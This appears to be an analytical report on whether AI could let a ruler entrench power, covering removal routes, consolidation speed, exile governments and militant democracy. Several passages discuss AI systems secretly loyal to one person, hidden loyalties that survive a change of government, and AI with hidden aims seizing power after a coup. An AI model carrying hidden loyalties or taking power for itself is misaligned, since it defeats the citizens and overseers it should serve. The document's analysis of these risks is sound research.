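A general strike helped end Kapp's coup in 1920 because Berlin could not function without the strikers. Automation would weaken strikes only if it covered jobs the state can't do without, such as running ports, power stations and railways. AI that writes reports or software does little to keep those services running. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 with mass production, but the estimate assumes the robots can do the work.

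Nobody knows when that will happen. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047. They gave the same odds that it would automate every occupation by 2116. The two questions are very similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

The evidence about taxes is better, because some governments already depend very little on taxpayers. Davidson and colleagues compare a state funded by AI companies with one funded by oil, since oil-funded governments tend to be less accountable. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one. Muammar Gaddafi's government got most of its revenue from oil, and a rebellion backed by foreign air strikes still overthrew it in 2011. Rulers who don't need taxpayers are therefore harder to control, but they can still be removed. Some of the taxpayers'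 leverage would also pass to the companies, because a ruler who gets most of the state's revenue from three firms has to keep their owners content or take the firms over.

### Foreign states, chips and suppliers

Nuclear weapons already make some rulers harder for other countries to remove. Foreign troops were able to remove Jammeh from the Gambia, but no foreign government would lightly invade Russia or North Korea. An AI lead would make removal harder still if it let a ruler defeat other countries' weapons and do without their trade. Stead and Hobbs argue that the lead would have to reinforce itself, so that rivals could never catch up.

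Russia and Ukraine are still catching up with each other in military automation. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault by robots alone that Russian drones defeated, so Ukraine's automation did not remove Russia's ability to resist. This is stronger evidence about foreign armies than about civilians, who have no drone factories.

Most rulers also depend on AI hardware they don't control. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia made 83 percent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Suppliers can sometimes cut off access quickly, as Starlink, the American satellite internet service, did in February 2026 when it blocked the Russian military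 from using its terminals. According to Noone, this gave Ukraine an edge in controlling its robots. Withholding chips works more slowly, because those already installed keep working for years.

This dependence constrains foreign rulers far more than it would constrain an American president, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Starlink are all under US law. The Anthropic case shows how hard the US government can press a company that resists. A president who seized power in the United States would still need Taiwan to supply new chips and engineers to keep coming to work.

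### Which combinations would leave nothing open?

No single capability closes all seven routes. Loyal automated forces come closest, since they would weaken all five domestic routes at once.

As a rough calculation, suppose each of the seven routes independently has a 5 percent chance of removing a ruler in any ten years. Together they give a 30 percent chance. If loyal machines cut the five domestic routes to 1 percent each, the total falls to 14 percent, most of it from foreign states and death. Cutting all seven to 1 percent leaves 7 percent per decade, which would make a ruler very secure for a lifetime but still adds up to about an even chance of removal over a century.

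Closing every route of removal would take at least four things together: forces that obey only the ruler; an automated supply of the electricity, parts and chips those forces need; protection from foreign states; and a way for the regime to survive the ruler's death. A ruler who had all four would no longer need to control the courts or rig elections, though doing so would probably have helped the ruler reach that position.

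Countries differ in how many routes of removal are already closed. North Korea's courts and elections cannot remove its ruler, and the state suppresses protest, has nuclear weapons and has passed power from father to son twice, all without advanced AI. The ruler still depends on guards and generals, so machines that obey him could remove one of the few domestic dangers he has left. An established democracy would have to lose many more checks first, and people could object to each loss.

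A ruler might also lose power to their own AI systems. Davidson and colleagues think a coup using AI systems with hidden aims of their own might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. That would remove the ruler but leave citizens no better off. The danger might deter a cautious ruler, though an overconfident one could ignore it.

### Which closures could people undo?

The institutional changes are easier to undo early on. Parliament can end a state of emergency, a new defense secretary can split up a drone command, and judges' terms run out. Surveillance equipment is easy to switch off, but the next government may prefer to keep it, just as Zambia's President Hichilema kept the powers he inherited. A lead in AI can fade if rivals get enough chips and talent.

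Military automation is harder to reverse once machines have replaced people. A successor could order the robots to stand down, but training a new officer corps takes many years. An army can still reverse the change while it has enough human units to resist its machines, but once those units are gone, the decision is up to whoever commands the machines.

Hidden loyalties may be the hardest to remove because a new government wouldn't know which systems had them. It might have to replace software across the state while still relying on it to pay pensions and guard the borders. Any systems it missed could stay in place indefinitely, whereas Orbán's judges must eventually retire.

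## How much could AI shorten the time a new ruler needs?

How much time AI could save a new ruler depends mostly on whether it can speed up the slowest task, which has usually been winning over people with weapons or waiting for somebody's term to end. Hitler outlawed every other party within six months, but he needed 18 months to deal with the army and the president. These tasks overlapped, so using AI to outlaw the parties faster would not have shortened the 18 months. No ruler has yet consolidated power with advanced AI, so any estimate of the time saved is a projection.

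### Five tasks and what would still take time

Drafting laws rarely slowed new rulers down, and AI would make it faster still. A ruler's lawyers could use AI to write a constitution in a day and to search every existing statute for forgotten emergency powers. Davidson and colleagues list this search for loopholes among the ways exclusive access to AI could help a leader. A good loophole could save months if it let the ruler avoid a vote. But better drafting would not have given Chávez more votes in Venezuela's closely divided parliament, which is why he waited almost two years for the law that enlarged the supreme court.

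Staffing the state with loyal people takes longer. Officials can be dismissed quickly, as Erdoğan showed with his decrees, but their work goes undone until someone loyal takes over. With AI, a ruler might dismiss a whole office and have AI systems do its work. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who demands AI systems that put presidential directives first and only minimally check whether an order is legal. In this scenario, officials resign in protest, so the president doesn't have to fire them.

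The president's staff would still have to connect the new systems to decades of old records and find out which jobs the systems do badly. Few people know AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) better than the researchers at OpenAI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people there, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That trade would still leave most of the team in place.

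AI could probably draw up a list of opponents within hours if the state already held the data. The day after Turkey's failed coup, its judicial council had a long list of judges to suspend, so a well-prepared government can do this quickly without AI. Arresting people is slower. Suppose a ruler wants to detain 10,000 people and has 2,000 reliable police officers, who work in teams of four, and each team makes two arrests a day. The arrests will take ten days however quickly AI produces the names, and people on the list will start to hide after the first night.

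Securing the army has taken rulers the longest, unless they already led it. Surveillance could help a ruler choose which officers to dismiss, but it wouldn't make the remaining ones loyal. Armed machines that obey the ruler would save the most time, and the ruler might not need many of them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He adds that current American law might allow the government to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions. A president could secure such an army in a day if it already existed, but building one would require factories.

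Controlling information involves both fast and slow work. Fidesz took eight years to gather its friendly media under one foundation. With AI, a ruler could more cheaply drown out the remaining independent outlets with huge amounts of tailored material, and could start within days. It is much less clear how soon people would believe this material, and flooding the media may teach citizens to distrust everything, including the government.

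### Tools that improve while the ruler consolidates

AI might also keep improving while the new ruler consolidates power. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

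If the trend held, the length of tasks AI can do would double five times during an 18-month consolidation like Hitler's, a 32-fold rise. A ruler who began with AI that could do 27-hour tasks would end with AI that could do 864-hour tasks, about five months of full-time work.

These figures measure software work, not political power. Writing five months' worth of code doesn't make a general obey, and a ruler whose AI handles tasks 32 times as long isn't 32 times as hard to remove. The growth also matters less for rulers who move quickly, since task length would have only about tripled over Sisi's six months, in fewer than two doublings. Opponents who can buy the same models gain as much as the ruler does.

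The trend is fairly solid. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with less certain estimates of how long the tasks take people, and found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A change of that size would put the rise over 18 months between 23-fold and 47-fold. The estimates of the horizons themselves are less reliable and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

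The statistician William Fithian raises a different problem: multiplying task length by the same factor need not add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so this is more a reason to discount early progress than recent progress.

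A more serious limit is that AI may help less with tasks where correctness is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 but warns that it may not extend to such tasks. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Deciding which general to promote is also hard to check, because it takes judgment and a ruler may not learn for years whether the choice was right.

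### Could a lead in AI research widen within months?

The fastest scenarios depend on AI that does AI research. A developer that automated its research first could use each system to build the next one sooner. Davidson and colleagues argue that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap this way. At the current pace, a developer three months ahead can automate software tasks about 1.8 times as long as those its rival can. If the length of tasks AI can automate doubled every month, the same lead would make them eight times as long.

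There is some evidence that the feedback has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the developer of Claude from the inside. According to The Rundown AI, its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the result as a warning, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that no clear bottleneck stands in the way and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people,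 less than a year away.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company writes that its people still set research priorities and judge the results, and that overall progress probably won't keep up with measures such as the amount of code written.

Even a huge lead in AI would help a ruler only if they controlled the leading developer and could keep its best systems from everyone else. An American or Chinese leader, or the head of the company, might manage that. President Maro of Velmara would have to buy access from the developer, and her opponents could buy the same access.

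Davidson is especially worried about what happens after a coup. In the AXRP interview, he says that soldiers who had seized power in Ghana later handed it back because so much of society was dissatisfied and wouldn't cooperate. A ruler with sufficiently powerful AI could use it to replace those people. He also says that would-be autocrats normally need an ideology their supporters can rally behind, which limits how openly they can grab power, but that machines wouldn't need one. In the report he wrote with colleagues, he adds that if the coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, its leaders might go on to dominate the rest of the world, which would also remove outside pressure.

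Human allies may not wait to be replaced. By the logic of Sudduth's model of purges, officers who see robots arriving to replace them should attempt a coup at once, because their chance of success is about to fall sharply. Gradual automation would therefore be dangerous for a ruler whose allies understood what was happening. A ruler could avoid the danger by automating suddenly or in secret, or by starting while the officers still believed the robots were meant for a foreign enemy.

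### Why the state may change slowly anyway

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main argument against such speed in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four processes: inventing AI methods, developing products, people deciding to adopt those products, and the technology spreading through the economy. Each has its own speed limit, so they expect AI's large effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. Narayanan compares AI to electricity, which required owners to reorganize their factories, and notes that self-driving cars took decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous.

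Governments have more of these obstacles than most organizations. Their records are kept in incompatible systems, and their work is full of exceptions that nobody wrote down. The officials who would have to explain those exceptions are about to lose their jobs, so they have a strong reason to explain them badly.

Agents also remain unreliable on real work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had risen since March, from 23 and 13 percent, though researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), one projection based on METR's chart implied that by September agents would complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours with 80 percent reliability. That time horizon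 was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents were 80 percent reliable only on real tasks of about 12 minutes. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible.

Small error rates add up when office work takes many steps. If a pension claim takes ten steps and an AI system gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it handles only about 60 percent of claims without a mistake. The same arithmetic applies to soldiers' pay, which a ruler might care about more than pensions.

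Even reliable agents may speed up an organization less than expected. Narayanan points out that at many software companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet these companies still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. People hand AI the tasks they can specify clearly and are left with necessary work that is hard to specify. In a dictatorship, this work might include judging whether a provincial governor's vague answer means yes.

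Factory output sets another limit. Suppose a ruler wants 50,000 armed robots and the country can build 500 a month. That takes more than eight years, or just over two if output doubles every six months. If 5,000 are enough, as Davidson's 10 percent would suggest, it takes ten months, or eight with the same doubling. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the time depends on the size of the force a ruler needs. Davidson and colleagues agree that building a significant military force is slow and visible today, and expect this to change only once AI can automate physical as well as mental work.

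Finally, some steps take time because of rules or people. Judges serve out their terms, a referendum needs a campaign, and an undecided colonel wants to see what the other colonels do. A ruler can break the rules, but that gives opponents the kind of clear, sudden breach that helped opponents in South Korea and Peru.

### How well the slow view applies to rulers

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, disputes its evidence that adoption is slow. The essay noted that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The reply calls such measures "somewhat twisted" and argues that even a slow transformation can differ in kind from earlier ones. The second point matters for entrenchment because a ruler who took twenty years to replace the army with machines would end up no easier to remove than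 one who did it quickly.

The philosopher Dan Williams describes the opposing view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). People who hold this view expect AI to automate AI research within a few years and then transform the world very quickly, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams points out that each of their claims is about both where AI is heading and how fast. Someone can therefore agree that AI is heading toward replacing soldiers and officials but doubt that it will do so within one presidential term.

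Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, has since said that his and Kapoor's framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the speed of social change, and say institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. In his note on software companies, Narayanan adds that human bottlenecks are useful because they keep people in control, and that full self-improvement could upset this balance.

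This argument is stronger for the economy than for a ruler. Part of the economy's delay comes from safety rules, lawsuits, and millions of firms that each decide for themselves. A ruler can suspend the rules, ignore the lawsuits and decide for everyone in the government. The ruler also needs AI to work well only in the few places where it would keep opponents from acting. But a ruler can't build a factory, clean up a database or make an unreliable agent reliable by decree. Those limits are the better reason to doubt that a ruler who started in 2026 could use AI to finish in weeks.

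### Defenders can use AI too

In Velmara, the constitutional court took 180 days to undo Maro's police decree. Suppose her opponents have AI that reads every official document on the day it appears, explains what has changed and drafts a legal complaint. They might notice the decree in one day instead of 14 and collect enough signatures in three days instead of 30. If the judges also used AI to go through the evidence and ruled in 55 days instead of 111, and the police still took 25 days to return to their ministry, the total would be 84 days, less than half the original time. The court's ruling and the police's return would take up 80 of those days.

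AI could also help opponents coordinate. Opposition parties could use it to compare their programs and find a common platform within days, and volunteers could use it to read photographs of thousands of vote tallies overnight. It would be less useful to an officer who wants to know whether colleagues would refuse an order, because asking them is dangerous and a chatbot is no safer if the ruler can read the conversation.

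Access to AI therefore matters as much for defense as for attack. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing AI's strategic abilities with legislatures, oversight bodies and, where it is safe, the public. They also want governments to use AI to secure critical systems before AI's hacking abilities spread.

Even with equal access to AI, defenders would still have one disadvantage. Both sides are slow mainly where they depend on people, and a ruler can try to replace those people with machines. Defenders can't do the same, because a court ruling or a parliamentary vote has authority only if judges or elected members make it. But they can set part of the response in advance, as South Korea's constitution does for martial law.

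### Which steps could shrink, and by how much

The estimates in this table are judgments based on the arguments above, not measurements. They assume AI somewhat better than that of December 2026, but not full recursive self-improvement.

| Step | Could shrink to | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting laws and finding loopholes | Days | This is text work, and lawyers can check it. |
| Listing opponents | Days | The computing is easy if the state already holds the data. |
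| Flooding the media | Days | Material is cheap to produce, though people may not believe it. |
| Taking command of an army that is already automated | Days | The machines obey whoever the chain of command names. |
| Replacing officials who do routine work | Months | Old records, exceptions and unreliable agents slow it down. |
| Building a small loyal robot force | Months at best | Factories set the pace, and people may notice. |
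| Replacing most of a human army | Hardly at all (still years) | It needs far more robots, and officers may strike first. |
| Arresting opponents and closing offices | Hardly at all | The police have to do it, and it was already fairly quick. |
| Winning over human officers | Hardly at all | They wait to see what other officers do. |
| Waiting for terms, elections and licenses to end | Hardly at all | The dates are fixed unless the ruler openly breaks the law. |

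The rows for the army make the biggest difference. If Velmara's soldiers are human, AI might shorten Maro's consolidation by some months, but it would still take years. If an earlier government had bought an automated army and placed it under the president's sole command, she might need only weeks. In the hazard model, the window shrank from 19 years to 1.5 when a ruler's risk of removal halved every year instead of every five years. Going from years to weeks would be a far bigger acceleration. But building that army would have taken years before she took office, and during that time her opponents could still have won a vote about who should command it.

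## Can governments in exile and non-recognition keep a later reversal possible?

When a ruler takes full control of a country, the people who lost may go abroad and claim to still be its lawful government. Other countries can support them through non-recognition, which means refusing to accept the ruler's government as lawful. This has rarely, if ever, brought down a ruler by itself, but it has kept money, embassies and legal claims out of rulers' hands for as long as half a century. It has also affected what people rebuilt after a regime fell.

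### Who is the state, and who speaks for it?

Recognizing a state means accepting that a country exists in law, while recognizing a government means accepting that certain people speak for that country. A state normally survives a change of government, even an illegal one. After a coup in Velmara, the country would keep its treaties, debts and United Nations (UN) membership, and the dispute would be about who may act on its behalf.

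Talmon (1998), in *Recognition of Governments in International Law*, distinguishes two meanings of recognition. A foreign ministry that recognizes a government may mean that it is willing to have official relations with it, or may be giving an opinion on its legal status. A judge who has to decide which of two central bank boards controls an account needs to know the ministry's opinion on legal status. In *Who is a legitimate government in exile?*, Talmon adds that a government in exile is only an organ of its state, so it can't exist unless the state still exists in law.

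International law usually favors whoever has effective control. People who independently run a country's territory can become its legal government even if they broke its constitution to take power. This rule is practical, because somebody has to issue passports and answer for attacks on embassies, but it rewards successful usurpers.

A competing principle holds that unlawful acts create no rights, so other states should not treat an illegal conquest as valid. The principle has limits, because ordinary people have to live under the conqueror's administration. In 1971, the International Court of Justice, the UN's top court, told states to treat South Africa's rule over Namibia as illegal, but said they could still accept registrations of births, deaths and marriages there. The principle is also much less useful against a homegrown dictator, because international law prohibits conquest but has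 no general rule against coups.

### The Baltic states, 1940 to 1991

Soviet troops occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940, and rigged elections produced parliaments that asked to join the Soviet Union. Sumner Welles, the acting US secretary of state, condemned the takeover on July 23. The Soviet Union annexed all three countries in early August. Refusing to recognize the annexation remained official US policy until 1990 or 1991, according to the University of Maryland's *United States Non-Recognition Policy*. More than fifty countries eventually refused to recognize it, according to *The Triumph of Principle*, an article on an Estonian community website.

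The United States could not force the Soviet army out, but it froze the funds of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, including what The Daily Signal describes as a great deal of Latvian gold. It also did not send back refugees from Soviet rule, according to Estonian World's *How the Welles Declaration helped keep Estonia legally alive for 51 Years*. The Latvian and Lithuanian legations in Washington stayed open until 1991, and Estonia's diplomats worked from a consulate in New York. The United States did not recognize any exile government. It dealt with diplomats whom the last independent governments had appointed. This became awkward as the diplomats grew old, because nobody had clear authority to appoint their successors.

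The safety of the Baltic states' gold abroad depended on the host government's policy. Sweden recognized the Soviet annexation and handed its Baltic deposits to Moscow. Britain held on to its Baltic deposits until 1967, then sold the gold to settle British claims against the Soviet Union. Both countries compensated the Baltic states in the 1990s.

Lithuania declared its independence restored in March 1990, but the United States did not resume full relations with it until September 1991, after a coup in Moscow had failed and Estonia and Latvia had also declared full independence. Although the United States had insisted for fifty years that Lithuania was still a state, it waited almost eighteen months to recognize the government in Vilnius. It waited partly because it did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, but also because Soviet troops were still in the country.

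The three countries regarded themselves as old states that had regained their independence, rather than as new states that had left the Soviet Union. On that basis, Estonia and Latvia automatically gave citizenship only to people who had been citizens in 1940 and their descendants. People who had moved there under Soviet rule, mostly Russian speakers, had to apply and pass a language test. At first, this left roughly a third of Estonia's residents, and almost as many of Latvia's, without citizenship. Lithuania made the same legal claim but offered citizenship to nearly all its permanent residents, which shows that the claim allowed the stricter policy but did not require it. Lithuania had received far fewer immigrants, so being generous carried less political risk.

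The new governments also returned property that the Soviet authorities had nationalized, or paid compensation for it. A family could recover a house in Riga that its grandparents had lost in 1940, while tenants who had lived there for decades now had a private landlord. Restoring the old legal order after fifty years could harm people who had done nothing wrong. Estonia and Latvia also did not regain all the territory to which they had legal title, since Russia kept border districts that Moscow had taken from them in the 1940s.

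### Exile governments that returned, and those that did not

During the Second World War, several governments of German-occupied countries worked from London. Norway's government controlled one of the world's largest merchant fleets, which gave it an income and made it useful to the Allies. It went home in 1945, when Germany surrendered.

Poland's exile government had a similar legal claim and about 200,000 soldiers fighting alongside the Allies, far more than Norway's. But the Soviet army occupied Poland, and in July 1945 Britain and the United States switched their recognition to a Communist-dominated government in Warsaw. The exiles carried on in London for another 45 years. In December 1990 their last president, Ryszard Kaczorowski, gave the prewar presidential insignia to Lech Wałęsa, whom Polish voters had just elected. By then, strikes and negotiations inside Poland had ended Communist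 rule, and Wałęsa's authority came from the voters rather than from the claim the exiles had preserved.

The Spanish Republic's exile government is a clearer failure. It set itself up in Mexico after losing the civil war to Franco, and Mexico recognized it until 1977. In 1946 the UN recommended that its members withdraw their ambassadors from Madrid, but it dropped the recommendation in 1950 and admitted Franco's Spain in 1955. Democracy returned only after Franco died, under a king he had chosen rather than a restored Republic. The exile government dissolved itself after the free election of June 1977.

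### Venezuela's frozen gold

Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, declared himself interim president in January 2019, arguing that Nicolás Maduro's 2018 reelection was invalid and had left the presidency vacant. More than fifty countries recognized him, but the army stayed with Maduro. Guaidó therefore controlled embassies and companies abroad but no ministries, and he couldn't appoint a police chief. His allies in the opposition voted in December 2022 to end the interim government.

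Britain's recognition of Guaidó kept Maduro from Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that British courts had to accept the government's statement that Guaidó was president. Guaidó's side won a further ruling in 2022 but never received the gold.

US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, but the gold stayed in London. It is now worth about $4 billion, roughly twice what the British court valued it at in 2022 (Martinez 2026, *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*). Rodríguez wrote to King Charles about it in July, soon after earthquakes killed thousands of Venezuelans (Lopez 2026, *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London*). The freeze has outlasted both men's claims to the presidency, and it has kept the money from earthquake victims as well as from the government.

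### Myanmar, Afghanistan and Belarus in 2026

Myanmar's ambassador to the UN, Kyaw Moe Tun, supports the National Unity Government (NUG), which elected lawmakers and their allies formed after the 2021 coup. In September 2026, the military-backed government announced that it had revoked his status. On December 2, the UN's Credentials Committee, whose nine member countries examine who may represent each UN member, postponed a decision, as it had in earlier years, which left him in place, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026).

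Kyaw Moe Tun kept Myanmar's UN seat because he already had it. The committee, which includes China and Russia, did not rule for either side, so Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026) overstates the outcome when it calls it a public rejection of the military's leader. The military has meanwhile represented Myanmar before the ICJ, which ruled on November 19 that the country had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority. Burma Campaign UK concedes that the UN seat doesn't protect civilians from airstrikes. DVB reports at least 100 deaths in 63 airstrikes in the two weeks after the ruling. Resistance groups have their own territory and weapons to use against the army, and they would have those without the seat.

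Afghanistan's diplomats at the UN represent a republic whose government collapsed in 2021. The Taliban have repeatedly demanded the country's UN seat, according to Ariana News' *Afghanistan marks 80 years of UN membership amid ongoing dispute over representation* (2026). Afghanistan's representative, Nasir Ahmad Faiq, still holds it, but he did not address the annual gathering of world leaders in September (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*). His holding the seat keeps the Taliban out of the General Assembly, but no organized exile government exists for it to strengthen.

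In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko's government has kept the UN seat. The opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya fled the country after the disputed election of 2020. In November 2026 she opened an office in Warsaw for what she calls "our government in exile", according to Pozirk's *Cichanoŭskaja opens office in Warsaw* (2026). Lithuania, her previous host, had downgraded her security in 2025, a sign that her political standing there had also weakened. At the opening, she said that a strong Ukraine and a weakened Russia would create an opportunity for Belarus, so the opportunity she was preparing for depended on what others did.

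Much of the work of Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya's staff is practical. A center that opened on December 3 offers free advice on residence permits and doesn't require a valid passport, according to Pozirk's *Cichanoŭskaja’s office in Warsaw opens advice center for Belarusians* (2026). Since 2023, Lukashenko's government has refused to renew passports at its embassies, so Belarusians abroad have to risk going home to renew theirs or live without a valid one. An exile government can advise them, but few countries will accept a passport it issues.

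### Did legal claims cause any of these reversals?

| Case | What ended the ruler's control | What the legal claim changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway, 1945 | Germany's defeat | The old government could resume work at once. |
| Spain, 1975–1977 | Franco's death and reforms by his successors | Almost nothing |
| Poland, 1989 | Strikes, negotiations and Moscow's decision not to intervene | A ceremonial link to the prewar state |
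| Baltic states, 1991 | The weakening of Soviet power, and mass movements | Citizenship, property and quick diplomatic acceptance |
| Venezuela, 2026 | US forces removed Maduro, but his government survived | The gold stayed out of reach. |

None of these regimes fell because foreign governments had refused to recognize it. The Baltic case comes closest, and American and Baltic foreign ministers said in a joint statement published by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that the Welles Declaration had established a framework for eventually restoring statehood. But the other twelve Soviet republics also became independent in 1991, even though Western governments had long accepted them as part of the Soviet Union, so independence evidently didn't require fifty years of non-recognition.

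The comparison isn't perfect, because the Baltic movements were among the first to challenge Moscow and made it easier for other republics to leave. Legal continuity helped those movements agree on a demand. In August 1989, perhaps two million people formed a human chain across the three countries on the fiftieth anniversary of the pact in which Hitler and Stalin divided the region. Restoring the earlier states was a simpler goal than designing new ones, and it discouraged people from settling for more autonomy inside the Soviet Union. Non-recognition may therefore have contributed to the reversal, but nobody can say how much.

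A government in exile's claim can help restore democracy even if it has no effect on when the regime falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime has a 20 percent chance of collapsing within fifty years. If its opponents have kept nothing abroad, a collapse leads back to democracy 30 percent of the time and to another strongman otherwise. If they have kept an agreed successor, some money and an intact set of public records, democracy returns 60 percent of the time. The chance of restoring democracy within fifty years then rises from 6 to 12 percent. If the point of no return is defined as a chance below 10 percent, that difference alone would decide whether the country had passed it. The 60 percent figure may be far too hopeful, since exiles often quarrel and lose touch with people at home.

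The benefit is smaller when the ruler is less likely to fall. If a ruler had replaced soldiers with loyal machines and had only a 1 percent chance of falling within fifty years, the same preparations would add just 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a reversal.

Records may be the easiest thing to preserve for a later reversal. Estonia could restore citizenship and property after 1991 partly because prewar documents had survived. It now keeps copies of important state databases in a data center in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives them protection similar to an embassy's. Someone who seized power in Tallinn could falsify the land register there but would have trouble altering the copy in Luxembourg.

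### Could legal title keep AI away from a usurper?

The cases of gold and embassies did not involve AI, but they suggest how recognition could affect access to computing. Suppose President Maro cancels Velmara's election, and the government of a country where Velmara rents cloud computing recognizes Maro's exiled opponents instead. The cloud company could then refuse instructions from Maro's officials, much as the Bank of England refused Maduro's. It could also withhold chips that Velmara had paid for but not received, or end a license to use an AI model. This would work only for resources that belonged to the state. If Maro's supporters bought computing through private companies, the exiles would have no title to it, and the host government would need sanctions or export controls to stop the supporters.

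Cutting off a cloud account can take minutes, whereas the dispute over Venezuela's gold has lasted more than seven years. But a company will usually wait for its government to say who represents Velmara, and allies are often slow to agree on that after a coup. Velmara could prepare while it was still a democracy by signing cloud contracts that require regular approval from an independent body, such as a parliamentary committee with members abroad, and suspend service if the approval stops. This clause would be dangerous if the committee made a mistake or somebody impersonated it, since hospitals might be using the same account.

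Legal title would not affect chips already inside the country, or models that Maro's engineers had copied to their own servers. It would also be a poor way to save AI resources for a later government, because chips stored for four years would be badly outdated, whereas London's gold roughly doubled in value in that time. Exiles would do better to use the computing power themselves, for example to publish uncensored news or run services for citizens abroad.

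All of this could hamper a ruler like Maro, who needs foreign suppliers, far more than a president who seized power in the United States, because an exile government could not control data centers on US soil.

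## May a democracy restrict would-be entrenchers before they act?

Supporters of militant democracy try to keep a democracy from falling by legally restricting people who would use its freedoms to abolish it. Judges who act early may punish people for something they would never have done, but if they wait for proof of a party's plans, they may lose their independence before it arrives.

### Loewenstein's argument

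Loewenstein (1937), a German constitutional lawyer who left for the United States after the Nazis took power, made the classic case for militant democracy in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*. He argued that fascism was a technique for gaining power rather than a set of ideas. Fascists had learned to follow the law carefully while they won seats in parliament, used free speech to discredit parliament, and built private armies that they described as self-defense. He thought a democracy that gave every party the same rights could not stop them, so he wanted laws against each part of the technique, such as party militias and political uniforms.

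Germany's Weimar Republic had tried such restrictions half-heartedly. In 1922, after nationalists murdered the foreign minister, it passed a law to protect itself, but Bavaria openly defied the law and judges weakened it. A ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months in 1932, and some state governments didn't enforce it. Loewenstein also noticed that after the election of September 1930, any constitutional amendment against the extremists needed their votes. By his account, then, the republic had lost this way of stopping Hitler more than two years before he became chancellor.

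Loewenstein compared Europe's democracies to countries under siege and wanted to rescue them "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". He raised the objection himself that repression doesn't kill movements. Germany outlawed socialist organizations from 1878 to 1890, and the socialists came back stronger. He replied that socialism was an idea and fascism only a technique. This reply is the weakest part of the article, since plenty of fascists believed what they said about race and nation. His own examples also count against him. After Czechoslovakia dissolved its German Nazi party, Konrad Henlein founded a legal replacement, which won more votes than any other party in 1935.

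### What Germany built after 1945

West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, contains three defenses of this kind. The Constitutional Court can ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". It can also declare that a person who uses rights such as free speech to fight that order has forfeited them. The third defense prevents any majority from amending away human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the federal system. Hitler's Enabling Act passed with the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional amendment, and this third defense would make a similar act void.

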